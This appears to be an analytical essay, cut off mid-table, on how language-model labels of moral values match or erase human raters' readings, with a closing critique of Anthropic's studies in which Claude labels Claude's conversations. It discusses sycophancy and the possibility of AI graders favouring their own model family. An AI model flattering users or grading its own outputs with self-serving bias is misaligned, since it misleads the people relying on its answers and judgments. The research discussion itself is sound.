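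In the 2025 Learning With Disagreements competition, systems predicted both the split among raters and each individual rater's answer. The four datasets covered irony, sarcasm, paraphrase and logical inference, but not moral content. On irony, the winning system's predicted split differed from the raters' split by about 0.21, compared with 0.26 for always predicting the most common split. It got 28.9% of individual raters' answers wrong, compared with 31.6% for always giving the most common answer.

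The winning system put a rater's earlier answers into the language model's prompt, which improved its predictions considerably. Adding details such as age and gender barely helped, but this doesn't show whether demographic groups read values differently. The results are weak evidence of how well the system would predict new raters' answers, because everyone in the test data was also in the training data.

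### Values, ambiguity or carelessness

A 60–40 split among five raters can mean that people weigh values differently, that the text supports two readings, or that two raters were not paying attention. The soft label is the same in each case, but researchers should report a conflict of values, consider adding context to an ambiguous text, and discard careless answers.

Asking raters a second question can sometimes distinguish disagreement about values from careless or differing readings of the text. In *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), three people judged 100 everyday dilemmas. They agreed almost perfectly on which action was best for the person described (kappa 0.92), but much less on which action was right (kappa 0.32 to 0.36). They had evidently read the text carefully and understood it in the same way, so their disagreement was probably about values.

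The distinction is less clear for value labels, because raters' own values can affect what they see in a text, as Epstein and colleagues found. Two people may disagree about whether a post expresses humility partly because one of them cares more about humility. More context would help to identify ambiguity. If the raters agree once they learn who wrote the post and what it was replying to, the original text was unclear.

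Disagreement caused by carelessness is easier to reduce. Ni and colleagues counted a text among the most divided only if at least two raters dissented from the majority. If each of five raters slips independently on 10% of texts, at least one rater will slip on 41% of texts, but two or more will slip on only 8%. The rule would also exclude a text in which one attentive rater noticed an appeal to sanctity that the other four missed.

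A second round of checking can save such readings. For one of the competition's datasets, four annotators labelled each item and explained their choices, then judged whether each label and explanation was valid. A label that its annotator cannot defend on a second look is probably a mistake. If other annotators accept the reason for a label, it reflects a real alternative reading, even if nobody else chose it at first. The procedure takes a lot of work, with 7,732 validity judgments for only 500 items, but a researcher could reserve it for the texts on which raters split.

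## Whose readings the model's labels match

When raters disagree about a text, a single label cannot match all of them. A model's labels may show group bias, agreeing with some demographic groups, such as white or college-educated readers, more often than with others. Separately, giving each text only one label erases the minority's reading, whoever holds it.

### Equal treatment of groups can still erase a reading

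Suppose 30% of readers see a moral violation in each of 1,000 forum posts. The number of violations a researcher reports then depends on who labels the posts:

| Who labels each post | Posts reported as violations |
|---|---|
| One randomly chosen reader | about 300 |
| The majority of three randomly chosen readers | about 216 |
| The majority of five randomly chosen readers | about 163 |
| The majority of all readers | 0 |
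| A model that always gives the most common reading | 0 |

Small panels sometimes choose the minority reading by chance, because two of three randomly chosen readers will sometimes belong to the 30%. A model that always gives the most common reading never does, so it would find no violations in the forum and still score 100% against the majority label of all readers.

Whether this also amounts to group bias depends on who the 30% are. If 30% of women and 30% of men see the violation, the model agrees with 70% of each group, and a test for group bias finds none. Evidence that a model treats groups equally is therefore not evidence that it preserves minority readings. Suppose instead that half the readers are women, and that 60% of the women and none of the men see the violation. The model's labels are the same, but they now match all of the men and only 40% of the women.

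### Four tasks with known raters

Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, looked for group bias in four sets of ratings that record the raters' demographics.

| Dataset | What raters judged | Texts used | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLPositionality | whether a social media post is toxic | 299 | 1,082 |
| POPQUORN offensiveness | how offensive a Reddit comment is, from 1 to 5 | 1,500 | 262 |
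| POPQUORN politeness | how polite an email is, from 1 to 5 | 3,718 | 506 |
| Wikipedia | whether a comment on an edit is toxic | 2,095 | about 3,000 |

Rating offensiveness or politeness is close to moral labelling, because raters have to decide whether someone's words break a norm, and people with different values judge that differently. But the ratings don't identify the values involved. A rater who calls a comment offensive hasn't indicated whether it offends against care, loyalty or sanctity, and a polite email can express any of the three.

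GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash labelled the texts under three differently worded prompts, producing 75,223 labels. Brown and colleagues compared each label with each rater's answer for that text and counted only exact matches as agreement. They then used logistic regression to estimate how a rater's gender, race and education affected the odds of a match, controlling for the prompt and how much the text's raters disagreed.

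The demographic effects were small. Brown and colleagues express them as probabilities between 0.46 and 0.55, apparently on a scale where 0.5 means the rater's group makes no difference. If so, the largest effect makes the odds of agreement 1.22 times as high for one group as for the other. A model that matched 50% of one group's ratings would match 55% of the other's, and a model that matched 80% would match 83%.

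The group that the models agreed with more also changed from one dataset to the next. The models agreed more with white raters on offensiveness and politeness, but more with non-white raters on the toxicity of social media posts. They agreed less with men on those posts and more with men on the Wikipedia comments. Within a dataset, the three models generally agreed more with the same groups. Brown and colleagues infer that these differences come from the texts or the pool of raters, not from the models. That is plausible, but three models trained on similar text could also share a bias that has different effects on different tasks.

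Disagreement among the raters predicted a model's agreement with them far better than any demographic characteristic did. Much of this is arithmetic, as with the Reddit verdicts, because the more divided the raters are, the fewer of them a single label can match. The result is also evidence of erasure, since a single label leaves out the most readers on the texts where people disagree most.

Brown and colleagues found small average gaps for gender, race and education in these English datasets. They conclude that researchers who label with language models need not worry much about under-representing particular groups. That conclusion is broader than the data support, and the data do not justify using one label per text where the minority's reading matters.

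### Finer groups in the same ratings

Combining all non-white raters into one group can hide differences between them. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) used the same POPQUORN ratings but kept Black and Asian raters separate. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black raters scored the emails 0.028 more polite than the average rater, and Asian raters scored them 0.027 less polite. Pooling two such groups cancels out most of these differences from the average.

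Counting only exact matches also ignores how far apart two ratings are. Occhipinti and colleagues instead used a score that penalises larger distances more. For each of 23 open models, they compared the probabilities the model gave to the five answers with the distribution of each group's answers.

With no demographic information in the prompt, most models were closer to white raters than to Black or Asian raters. When the researchers pooled all three tasks, the third being to rate the intimacy of tweets, every model was closest to college-educated raters. Among instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow requests, the average gap between white and Black raters was 0.047, equivalent to shifting about 19% of the model's probability by one step on the five-point scale. Few Black raters judged any one text, so the spread of their answers is hard to estimate. The instruction-tuned models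 were still closest to white raters after Occhipinti and colleagues adjusted for the number of raters.

Brown and colleagues had also found that model labels matched white raters' labels more closely on both POPQUORN tasks, so the two studies mostly agree about the direction of the gap there. They disagree about whether a gap of this size matters. It probably doesn't matter to a researcher who wants a rough count of offensive comments, but it could matter a great deal to someone studying how Black and white readers differ, because the gap in the model's accuracy may be as large as the difference under study.

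Age, which Brown and colleagues did not test, seems to matter more than gender or education in these ratings. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić, 2026) gives the example of the comment "Women's studies is dumb though, stop defending your degree?" Raters under 30 gave it the maximum offensiveness score of 5, while most raters over 50 gave it a 1. GPT-5.2's errors were largest for raters over 50 on both offensiveness and politeness. Occhipinti and colleagues likewise found that most instruction-tuned models were closest to the youngest raters, although this varied by task.

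### Rules of thumb about social norms

Age also stood out in a study of social norms. *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on 400 rules of thumb, such as "You should always help out your family with money." The models were asked what share of people would probably agree with each rule, with five options ranging from under 1% to over 90%. For each rule, 50 people from a group of 100 American crowd workers had already answered the same question.

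To compare a model with a group, Galarnyk and colleagues numbered the options from 0 to 4 and took the group's most common answer, or mode. Their measure, ADA-Met (Absolute Distance Alignment Metric), is the distance between the two answers:

ADA-Met = | mode of the group's answers − model's answer |

If options 1 and 2 tie as a group's most common answer, the group's mode counts as 1.5, so a model that chose option 1 is 0.5 away. A refusal counts as the maximum distance of 4. Averaging the distances over the rules gives one figure for each model and group, and a lower figure means a closer match.

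Nine of the 11 models were closest to people aged 18 to 29, and the other two to people aged 30 to 39. All 11 were closest to people who had never married and to people without children. Galarnyk and colleagues conclude that the models align with younger, wealthier adults, but the evidence on wealth is weaker. Eight models were closest to people earning $75,000 to $100,000, while the other three, including GPT-4o, were closest to those earning less than $30,000.

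The sample was too small to establish much about any of these groups, with only 11 people over 50 and 15 in the favoured income bracket. Only half the workers answered for each rule, so the most common answer among people over 50 typically came from five or six of them. The published comparison gives the closest group for each model but not the margin, and some group would come first even if all the differences were tiny. Young people are also less likely to be married or have children, so the three results may reflect one difference.

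The wording of the question matters too, because the crowd workers had to guess what other people think, not give their own views. A model whose guesses match those of 25-year-olds may estimate public opinion as they do without favouring their norms.

The prompt affected the labels more than one would expect if the model consistently matched any group's readings. Under the plainest prompt, Llama 3.1 8B was 0.73 to 0.84 steps from the crowd's most common answer, depending on where the rules came from. When the researchers added a short description to each option, the distance rose to 2.37 to 2.56 steps.

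### How averaging creates and hides gaps

Reducing each group to its most common answer can turn a trivial difference into a large one, or conceal a large one. Suppose a model answers that 50% of people agree with a rule, and the raters are divided between that answer and the next one up:

| Share of raters who also answer "50%" | ADA-Met | Share of individual raters the model matches |
|---|---|---|
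| Young 51%, old 49% | young 0, old 1 | young 51%, old 49% |
| Young 90%, old 55% | young 0, old 0 | young 90%, old 55% |

In the first row, ADA-Met shows a gap of a full step between two nearly identical groups. In the second, it shows no gap, although the model matches far more young people than old people. Brown and colleagues compared labels with those of individual raters, so their method would show almost no gap in the first row and a large one in the second.

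This is one reason the two studies reached different conclusions. Brown and colleagues also had many more raters, and their regression separated the effects of gender, race and education, while Galarnyk and colleagues compared groups one characteristic at a time. The tasks differed too. One was to judge whether a comment is toxic, and the other was to estimate how many people accept a norm. Only Galarnyk and colleagues examined age, so the studies do not contradict each other on it.

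Galarnyk and colleagues also measured agreement among the labellers. Krippendorff's alpha was −0.032 among the people, slightly worse than chance, and between 0.109 and 0.155 among the models, depending on the prompt. The models also disagreed a good deal, though less than people did. Frontier models' moral reasons are also more alike than people's, so using several models instead of one would probably restore only part of the lost variety.

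### Raters who depart from the majority

Models' labels do not always match the majority label. In *Aggregation Artifacts in Subjective Tasks Collapse Large Language Models' Posteriors*, Chochlakis, Potamianos and colleagues (2024) compared six models with 11 individual raters, five of whom had labelled moral foundations in Reddit comments and six of whom had labelled emotions. They call raters "minority" if their labels often differed from the majority label, whatever their demographic group.

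Researchers estimated each model's default reading by having it label new texts after showing it examples with shuffled labels, which conveyed the format of the task but nobody's judgement. They then compared the model's labels with each rater's labels and with the majority label. On average, the majority label ranked at only the 33rd percentile for closeness of match. It should have been among the closest if the models had absorbed the majority's view.

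Raters who resembled the majority also tended to be further from the models' defaults, but the evidence for this is weak. The correlation was negative in 7 of 12 tests but statistically significant in only two of those, and one of the positive correlations was also significant. Each test set had 100 texts or fewer. Chochlakis and colleagues also counted three runs of the same model as separate data points, which makes the small sample of raters look larger than it is.

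Majority labels may be inconsistent because different raters are in the majority on different texts. Suppose one rater marks authority whenever a comment mentions a boss, and another only when the comment concerns obedience. If the majority agrees with the first rater on some texts and the second on others, its labels follow neither rule consistently, and a model may match either rater better than it matches the majority.

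Bulla and colleagues found nearly the opposite for GPT-4 on the same Reddit corpus, but they removed comments whose moral status was disputed, which would make the majority label more consistent. The studies also used different models and raters. Chochlakis and colleagues show that an unusual rater can be closer to a model than the majority is, but their results don't establish how often this happens, and newer models have since replaced the ones they used.

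A model whose default happens to resemble one unusual rater's reading still erases everyone else's, because it applies that one reading to every text.

### Asking a model to label as a member of a group

Researchers often try to recover a group's view through persona prompting, also called sociodemographic prompting, which puts a demographic profile in the prompt. For example, they might tell the model to rate a comment as a Black woman would. This method could help only with group bias, and recent tests suggest it often makes that bias worse.

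Occhipinti and colleagues gave their 23 models profiles with one or two characteristics and checked whether the ratings moved towards those of real people in the group. On offensiveness, the average shifts were:

| Group named in the prompt | How far the group's ratings differed from the overall human average | How far the profile moved instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
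| White | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 |
| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 |
| Men | +0.006 | −0.004 |

The models exaggerated the difference between Black raters and the average by about half. They also produced a difference for women, whose ratings were almost the same as everyone's. The profile for Black raters lowered the models' match with those raters by 0.074, and the profile for Black women lowered it by 0.087. These losses are larger than the exaggeration alone would cause. The models were presumably already rating comments too harshly, so raising their ratings, even by the right amount, moved them further from people's answers.

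On politeness, the same tendency made persona prompting look successful. The models rated emails much less polite than people did, averaging 0.38 against 0.58, and most profiles raised the models' ratings. This improved the match, but only 5 of the 11 profiles moved the models in the direction that the group actually differed from the average. The profiles had mostly corrected a general error, so the improved scores alone are not evidence that the models understood each group.

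Profiles helped nearly all the base models, which had no instruction training. But the base models gained only 0.014 on average after starting 0.077 behind the instruction-tuned ones, so the improvement is not a reason to use a base model.

Adding more demographic detail to the prompt does not reliably help either. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim, 2026) tested every combination of the demographic characteristics recorded in five datasets, using five open models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. On politeness, four of the five models did best with no profile, and adding the rater's race reduced Llama's weighted kappa from 0.349 to 0.252. On toxicity, four models improved with a profile. Mistral's kappa rose from 0.276 to 0.323 when the prompt gave the rater's political affiliation and whether the rater was LGBTQ.

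Kamruzzaman and colleagues report that performance usually peaked with one to three characteristics and fell when the prompt included all of them. Part of that peak may be luck, because eight characteristics can form 56 sets of three but only one set of eight, and the best of 56 attempts will usually beat a single attempt. Luck can't be the whole explanation, because there are 70 sets of four and these seldom did best. But a researcher who picks the best combination on one dataset should expect a smaller gain on the next.

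The problem also occurs in large, closed models. Mehrotra and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to estimate the average offensiveness rating within each age group. For people over 50, the estimate was off by more than 24 percentage points under every prompt they tried, and by 28 points when the prompt described the rater. Combining the model's labels with human ratings, including about 26 from people over 50, reduced the error to about 5 points.

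A persona also tends to make a group look more uniform than it is. In one of Occhipinti and colleagues' examples, four women rated a profane Reddit comment about politicians who tell women what to do with their bodies. Two found it not offensive at all, one chose the middle of the scale and one found it very offensive. When the prompt described the rater as a woman, Llama 3.1 70B gave "not offensive at all" a probability of 84% and "very offensive" almost zero.

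In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) studied this loss of variety more broadly. They asked 3,200 people open-ended questions, and did the same with four models that took on 16 identities, such as Black women, baby boomers and people with impaired vision. The models' answers were less varied than people's for almost every identity and on almost every measure. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to cover only three of five answer categories in 100 responses. Raising GPT-4's temperature did not solve this, because its text became incoherent before its range of meanings matched people's.

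Wang and colleagues also found that, on questions about identity and politics, personas often sounded more like outsiders imitating a group than like its members. When GPT-4 was prompted to give its views on immigration as a person with impaired vision, its answer mentioned being unable to see images of the crowds at the border. The effect did not appear when people and models judged whether messages were toxic, a task on which identity made little difference to anyone's answers. This fits the small gaps that Brown and colleagues found, although the toxicity test used only three messages. The models date from 2023. Wang and colleagues argue that later models will have the same faults if companies train them in the same way, but they did not test this.

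Even a perfect persona would not prevent erasure if it gave one answer per text. In the example of the 1,000 forum posts, suppose that 30% of every demographic group sees the violation. A model that correctly gave each group's majority reading would report no violations for any group. The comment about women's studies shows the same problem in real ratings, since one rater in their early fifties gave it a 5. An accurate persona for people over 50 would give it a 1 and lose that reading.

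*Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, by Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues (2026), found that GPT models also misjudged whole countries. They overestimated the moral concerns of some Western countries, such as the United States and Australia, and underestimated those of non-Western countries such as Nigeria and Indonesia. According to Dolan (2026), in *Scientists tested AI's moral compass*, the study compared the models' estimates for 48 countries with questionnaire answers from 90,802 people. It therefore tested how accurately the models estimated populations' moral concerns, not how they labelled texts.

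A person's earlier labels predict their reading of a text better than demographics do, as the winning system in the Learning With Disagreements competition also suggested. One of the raters Chochlakis and colleagues studied marked authority unusually often, even when a comment only mentioned an authority figure. When the prompt included examples labelled by this rater, the models' F1 score on the rater's authority labels rose in 11 of 12 tests. Without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o mini's score rose from 0.23 to 0.40. Its labels still matched the rater's poorly, and the method only works for people who have already labelled some texts.

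## Claude models labelling the values in Claude's conversations

Anthropic has published two studies of the values its Claude models express in conversations with users, and Claude models assigned the labels in both. The conversations are private, so nobody could check the labeller against a large set of human labels, as researchers did for tweets and Reddit comments. The studies also raise the problem of circularity directly, because the same company trained the labeller and the models it labelled.

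### From 700,000 conversations to 3,307 values

In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) started with a random sample of 700,000 conversations from the free and Pro versions of Claude.ai during one week in February 2025. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the model in 91% of them.

Many requests leave little room for values, so a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, first graded each conversation from 1 (purely objective) to 4 (purely subjective). "What's the capital of France?" is level 1, and "Should I become a vegetarian?" is level 4. Huang and colleagues kept the 308,210 conversations (44%) at levels 3 and 4. Level 3 includes technical questions such as how best to scale a database, and the researchers acknowledge that some of the conversations they kept contained no discernible values.

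Claude 3.5 Sonnet then read each conversation and answered separate prompts about the values the assistant expressed, the values the user expressed, and whether the assistant supported, resisted or reframed the user's values. It named each value in one to four words, without a list to choose from. If a user complained that a job didn't suit them and the assistant suggested reshaping the role, the label might be "personal agency". To protect privacy, the system dropped any value that appeared in only a few conversations. That left 3,307 values for the assistant and 2,483 for users.

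To organise the assistant's values, software grouped names with similar meanings, using k-means clustering. Haiku wrote descriptions of the groups, and the researchers corrected them by hand. Repeating this reduced the 3,307 values to 266 groups, then 26, then five. Practical values made up 31.4% of all mentions, epistemic values (about knowledge and reasoning) 22.2%, social values 21.4%, protective values 13.9% and personal values 11.1%.

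The table shows the most common individual values on each side, with the share of conversations in which the labeller found them:

| Value | Expressed by the assistant | Expressed by users |
|---|---|---|
| helpfulness | 23.4% | not in the top ten |
| professionalism | 22.9% | 1.5% |
| transparency | 17.4% | not in the top ten |
| clarity | 16.6% | 2.2% |
| thoroughness | 14.3% | 1.5% |
| efficiency | 6.6% | 2.6% |
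| authenticity | 6.0% | 3.8% |
| directness | not in the top ten | 1.5% |

The names of the values can mislead readers. The three tasks in which users most often expressed "authenticity" were writing marketing content, writing fiction and preparing career materials. Many of these users may just have wanted text that didn't sound fake, though the name suggests a deeply held personal value.

Rarer values varied with the subject. "Healthy boundaries" was unusually common in relationship advice, and "historical accuracy" in discussions of controversial events. These patterns are in one respect more credible than the overall totals, because a labeller that overuses "helpfulness" probably does so for most subjects, which distorts comparisons between subjects less than it distorts the totals. But free-form names also include words from the subject. A labeller that would write "accuracy" for a tax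 question may write "historical accuracy" for a question about a war, and "historical accuracy" is unlikely to be common outside conversations about history.

### How the prompts shaped the counts

The first instruction in the prompt for labelling the assistant's values was to look for where the assistant "endorses the user's values and helps the user achieve them". A labeller that follows this will find helpfulness in almost any competent reply. Huang and colleagues considered leaving out such baseline values, but kept them because serving the user is a large part of what the models express. That choice is reasonable, but it means that "helpfulness" ranks first partly because of how the prompt was worded.

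One of their published examples shows how much depends on the wording. In a conversation from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, a user asked for shorter titles for products such as plastic chillies and fake cream cakes, and the assistant supplied them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet labelled this conversation under three prompts:

| What the prompt covered | Labels |
|---|---|
| Assistant's values, including those implied by its choices | helpfulness, efficiency, clarity, practical competence |
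| Assistant's explicitly stated values, apart from ordinary politeness and professionalism | none |
| User's explicitly stated values | clarity, conciseness, efficiency |

The same thing happened across the whole sample when Huang and colleagues counted only stated values. The prominent ones then included "intellectual honesty" (2.6% of conversations), "harm prevention" (0.9%) and "epistemic humility" (0.8%). Claude therefore looks like a capable professional under the main prompt and a scrupulous adviser under the narrower one. Both descriptions can be accurate, because the prompts measure different things.

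Huang and colleagues found that Claude's values were concentrated on a few service values, while users' values were more diverse. Different counting rules weaken this comparison. To respect users' privacy, the researchers counted only explicit values for users, but they counted implied values for Claude. As a result, the labeller recorded 4.0 values per conversation for Claude and 1.48 for users. It recorded none for Claude in 1.4% of conversations, compared with 54.9% for users.

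Dividing by the number of mentions removes part of the imbalance. Claude's "helpfulness" appeared in six times as many conversations as users' "authenticity", but its share of mentions was only a little over twice as large (about 5.9% of Claude's mentions, compared with about 2.6% of users'). The five most common values account for 24% of Claude's mentions and about 8% of users'. Some of the remaining difference is probably real, since one assistant does similar work for people who want different things. The rest may come from the implied values, which are likely to be generic ones such as clarity and professionalism. Comparing only stated values for both Claude and users would be fairer.

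The share of conversations in which a user was found to express any value depended on the prompt. It was 45.1% with the prompt for users' values and 64.3% with the prompt about Claude's response, which also covered values that a user "strongly implies". The difference is about 59,000 conversations.

The main prompt may also have inflated the study's figures for "mirroring", where the same value appears on both sides of a conversation. Mirroring occurred in 20.1% of conversations where Claude supported the user's values and 1.2% of those where it strongly resisted them. Huang and colleagues ask whether mirroring is appropriate responsiveness or sycophancy, telling people what they want to hear. In the product-title conversation, "clarity" and "efficiency" appear on both sides only because the user asked for concise titles and got them. An instruction to look for places where the assistant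 helps users achieve their values will make ordinary competence count as mirroring.

### What the 98.8% measures

Six reviewers checked the labels on 80 conversations that users had submitted as feedback. They accepted the labels for the assistant's values in 98.8% of cases. The percentages correspond to whole numbers of conversations, which suggests that each one received a single verdict:

| Output checked | Accepted | Out of 80 | Published 95% margin |
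|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant's values, main prompt | 98.8% | 79 | ± 3.3 |
| Assistant's values, stated only | 98.8% | 79 | ± 3.3 |
| Users' values | 93.8% | 75 | ± 5.6 |
| Type of response | 90.0% | 72 | ± 6.7 |

The reviewers saw both the labels and the labeller's written reasoning. They were asked to think of the values they would have named, then check that the labels covered these well and that the reasoning didn't infer too much or too little. This is more demanding than asking whether a label seems acceptable, but people who have already read a plausible answer tend to anchor on it. The reviewers also judged a conversation's labels together. A list of four values could pass even if one was doubtful, so the 98.8% is not an accuracy rate for individual labels.

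Huang and colleagues list as a limitation that they did not test whether the reviewers agreed with one another. A high acceptance rate could therefore mean that the labels were good or that the reviewers were lenient. The researchers did report disagreement about the type of response, especially between mild and strong support. They also found that the labeller marked "strong support" too often when users asked for persuasive text, such as social media posts, so the published share of strong support, 28.2% of conversations, is probably too high.

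The 3.3-point margin of error is also a poor fit for a result this close to 100%, since adding it to 98.8% gives more than 100%. A Wilson interval, a standard method for percentages near 0 or 100, runs from about 93% to 99.8% for 79 successes out of 80. That range still accounts only for random sampling error. People may submit feedback because a reply was unusually good or bad, and a labeller might do better or worse on the routine conversations that nobody reports.

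The check barely tested rare values. At about four labels each, 80 conversations yield some 320 labels, enough to cover at most a tenth of the 3,307 values. Three-quarters of the values appeared in less than 0.04% of conversations, or fewer than about 125. Most of the undesirable values, which included "dominance" and "amorality", each appeared in about 0.01%, or some 30 conversations. A false positive rate of one in 10,000 would be enough to produce all of those appearances. Anthropic used these labels to find possible jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safeguards) for its safety teams to investigate, and the labels suit that purpose better than counting how often the values occur.

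Both prompts for the assistant's values scored 98.8%, although one can return four values for a conversation in which the other finds none. The reviewers evidently judged whether each output was a fair answer to its own prompt. The check is good evidence that the model rarely produced nonsense labels. It does not show whether people who labelled the conversations without seeing the model's answers would also have found professionalism in 22.9% of them, or in only half as many.

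### Four axes from 339 values

The second study, Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, came out in July 2026. It used 309,815 subjective conversations, roughly 5,000 for each combination of three models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7) and the 20 languages most common on Claude.ai. This design suits comparisons but gives Dutch as much weight as English, so the overall averages do not describe typical use.

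Researchers first merged the 3,307 earlier values by hand into 339. A Claude model then marked each of the 339 as present or absent in every conversation, producing about 105 million labels. The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian* identifies the labeller as Sonnet 4.6. A fixed list makes the conversations easier to compare than free-form names do. But the labeller could not record any value missing from the list, which came from a Claude model's labels of conversations held in February 2025.

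Anthropic then looked for values that tend to occur together, and used dimensionality reduction to summarise the 339 labels as positions on four axes:

| Axis | Values at one end | Values at the other |
|---|---|---|
| Deference and caution | accommodation, respect for preferences | responsible guidance, harm reduction |
| Warmth and rigor | encouragement, positive framing | accuracy, transparency |
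| Depth and brevity | nuance, critical thinking | brevity, compliance |
| Candor and execution | honesty, intellectual humility | results orientation, optimisation |

Anthropic adjusted the results for each conversation's task, topic and user-expressed values. The 2025 study shows why this matters. It reported that Claude 3 Opus resisted users more than the Sonnet models did, but people also used Opus for different work, including many more academic papers and stories. The difference in resistance did not survive when Huang and colleagues compared similar tasks:

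| Share of conversations with strong resistance | Mostly 3.5 Sonnet | 3.7 Sonnet | 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| All subjective conversations | 3.0% | 2.1% | 9.5% |
| Creative writing | 9.4% | 10.5% | 7.9% |
| Software development | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.0% |

Huang and colleagues conclude that Opus remained more "values-laden" within the same tasks. The values the labeller found in its replies support this, but Opus showed strong resistance least often in both tasks.

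After the 2026 adjustments, the differences between models were small. Anthropic measured them in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely individual conversations vary. Opus 4.7 averaged 0.24 towards caution and Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.14 towards deference, so they were 0.38 apart. If positions on the axis follow a bell curve, a random Opus 4.7 conversation would be more cautious than a random Sonnet 4.6 conversation about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if the models were the same.

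The values Claude expressed also varied by language, most of all on warmth and candor. Claude expressed the most warmth in Hindi and Arabic and the most rigor in English and Russian. Anthropic suggests that two people who submit the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, could form different impressions of its quality.

According to Anthropic's summary, the four axes capture 15% of the variation in Claude's values. The Decoder specifies that this is 15% of the variation left after adjusting for task, topic and users' values, so the axes must capture a smaller share of all the variation between conversations.

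The four axes capture 15% of the variation, which is modest but well above the roughly 1.2% they would capture if all 339 values varied independently and by equal amounts. The other 85% includes real differences between conversations, along with random labelling errors, which no axis can summarise. A reader who knows only that Sonnet 4.6 is "warm" therefore knows very little about which values a particular reply will express.

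Some of the 15% may also come from the labeller applying similar labels together. The values that contribute most to the warm end of the second axis are positive framing, warmth, positivity and encouragement, which are close to synonyms, so a labeller that marks one will tend to mark the others. Anthropic writes that more of the values at one end of an axis usually means fewer at the other, but The Decoder reports that values from opposite ends, such as depth and brevity or candor and execution, could appear in the same conversation.

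### How Anthropic checked the 2026 labels

Anthropic's main argument for the labels is that the profiles match people's impressions. Users have remarked that Opus 4.7 hedges more than other models, and Anthropic described Sonnet 4.6 as warm at launch. The Decoder points out that this is not an independent check, because some of the impressions are Anthropic's own. The test is also easy to pass, because a random guess at the warmest of three models would be right a third of the time, and people can choose which impressions to compare after seeing the results. Anthropic also called Sonnet 4.6 honest at launch, but honesty belongs to the candor end of the fourth axis, where Anthropic singles out Opus 4.7.

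One of the matches is also doubtful. Anthropic writes that Opus 4.7, a model known for rigor, leaned furthest towards rigor. But Anthropic's published averages are 0.17 towards warmth for Sonnet 4.6 and 0.10 towards rigor for Opus 4.6. The three models contributed equal numbers of conversations, so their averages should sum to roughly zero, which leaves about 0.07 towards rigor for Opus 4.7, less than for Opus 4.6.

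According to The Decoder, Anthropic also reviewed labels manually and tested for language bias with 800 conversations translated into eight languages. A translation test can help detect such bias, because if the labeller finds warmth in the Hindi version of a conversation but not in the English one, the language may be affecting the label. But translation can also make a text warmer or more formal, so a difference wouldn't show whether the translator or the labeller caused it. The test covered fewer than half of the 20 languages, and Anthropic does not rule out remaining bias.

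Polite language was one sign of Claude's warmth in Hindi and Arabic. Where polite forms are routine, a labeller could mistake ordinary manners for a value Claude was expressing. The adjustments might not remove this error, because they depend on the same tool's labels for users' values. If Sonnet 4.6 misses more of users' values in Hindi than in English, the adjustments will work less well in Hindi.

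### Does Claude label Claude differently?

Self-preference is a model's tendency to rate its own outputs above other models' outputs of the same quality. In value labelling, this bias might lead a model to see the values its training emphasised in replies from its own model family, whether or not those labels are flattering. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that Claude may be predisposed to find "helpful" behaviour because Anthropic trained it to be helpful. They reply that the same training may make the labels more accurate, since Claude may better understand the principles behind the replies. They also say that their prompts did not identify the assistant as Claude, although it was often recognisable. This is true of the value prompts, but the prompt for the subjectivity filter names Claude.

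The reply is somewhat persuasive if the aim is to recover what Anthropic intended. Knowledge that Claude is supposed to be honest about uncertainty may help a labeller correctly recognise a hedge as honesty where an outsider sees evasion, but it could also lead the labeller to mistake an evasive hedge for honesty. The study measures what Claude's replies express, and familiarity with the intention can make that harder to judge.

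The risk is greatest where Huang and colleagues use the labels as evidence about training. They found that many of the values fit the "helpful, harmless, honest" framework that guided Claude's training, and took this as support for the system generally behaving as intended. But a labeller trained under the same framework might describe many assistants in those terms. It also labelled ChatGPT as helpful in the product-title conversation. One example doesn't establish a pattern, but applying the prompts to thousands of WildChat conversations would show how much of Claude's profile is specific to Claude.

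In a related project, Anthropic compared graders from two developers. In November 2025, it published an automated measure of political even-handedness, on which its own Claude Sonnet 4.5 did well (Fortune, 2025). Sonnet 4.5 was also a grader. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a second round of grading by OpenAI's GPT-5 on 250 of the prompts. The two graders differed most over Meta's Llama 4, not over Claude.

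This is weak evidence against a strong bias towards Claude, but a grader can also favour itself by scoring a rival too low. Anthropic found that GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of replies even-handed when one of them sounded neutral but did not engage with the request. If this explains the gap, Claude was right to grade Llama 4 more strictly. The comparison concerned political balance, not values, and the two graders produced their scores in different ways, so Anthropic could not set exactly the same threshold for both.

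Evidence suggests that Claude can also be too critical of Claude's replies. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that when Claude is asked to describe a model's behaviour, it tends to name a problem even if the problem is minor. It may call agreement with a user "uncritical sycophancy", or a correct answer without hedging "overconfidence". This is partly because the tool's prompts encourage clear descriptions of harm. The direction of the error therefore seems to depend on the question, as Claude may over-report whatever the prompt asks about, whether that is helpfulness or faults. Neither result shows that Claude treats its own replies differently from another model's.

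A labelling bias matters to the July 2026 comparison mainly if it differed between the three models. If Sonnet 4.6 overused the label "encouragement" more for its own replies than for the other models' replies, it would create or enlarge a difference. Sonnet 4.6 came out as the warmest and most deferential of the three, and its own labels cannot show whether self-labelling contributed to that result.

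A labeller from a second developer would test this directly. Suppose both labellers marked "encouragement" in the same conversations, with these invented results:

| | Sonnet 4.6's conversations | Opus 4.7's conversations | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
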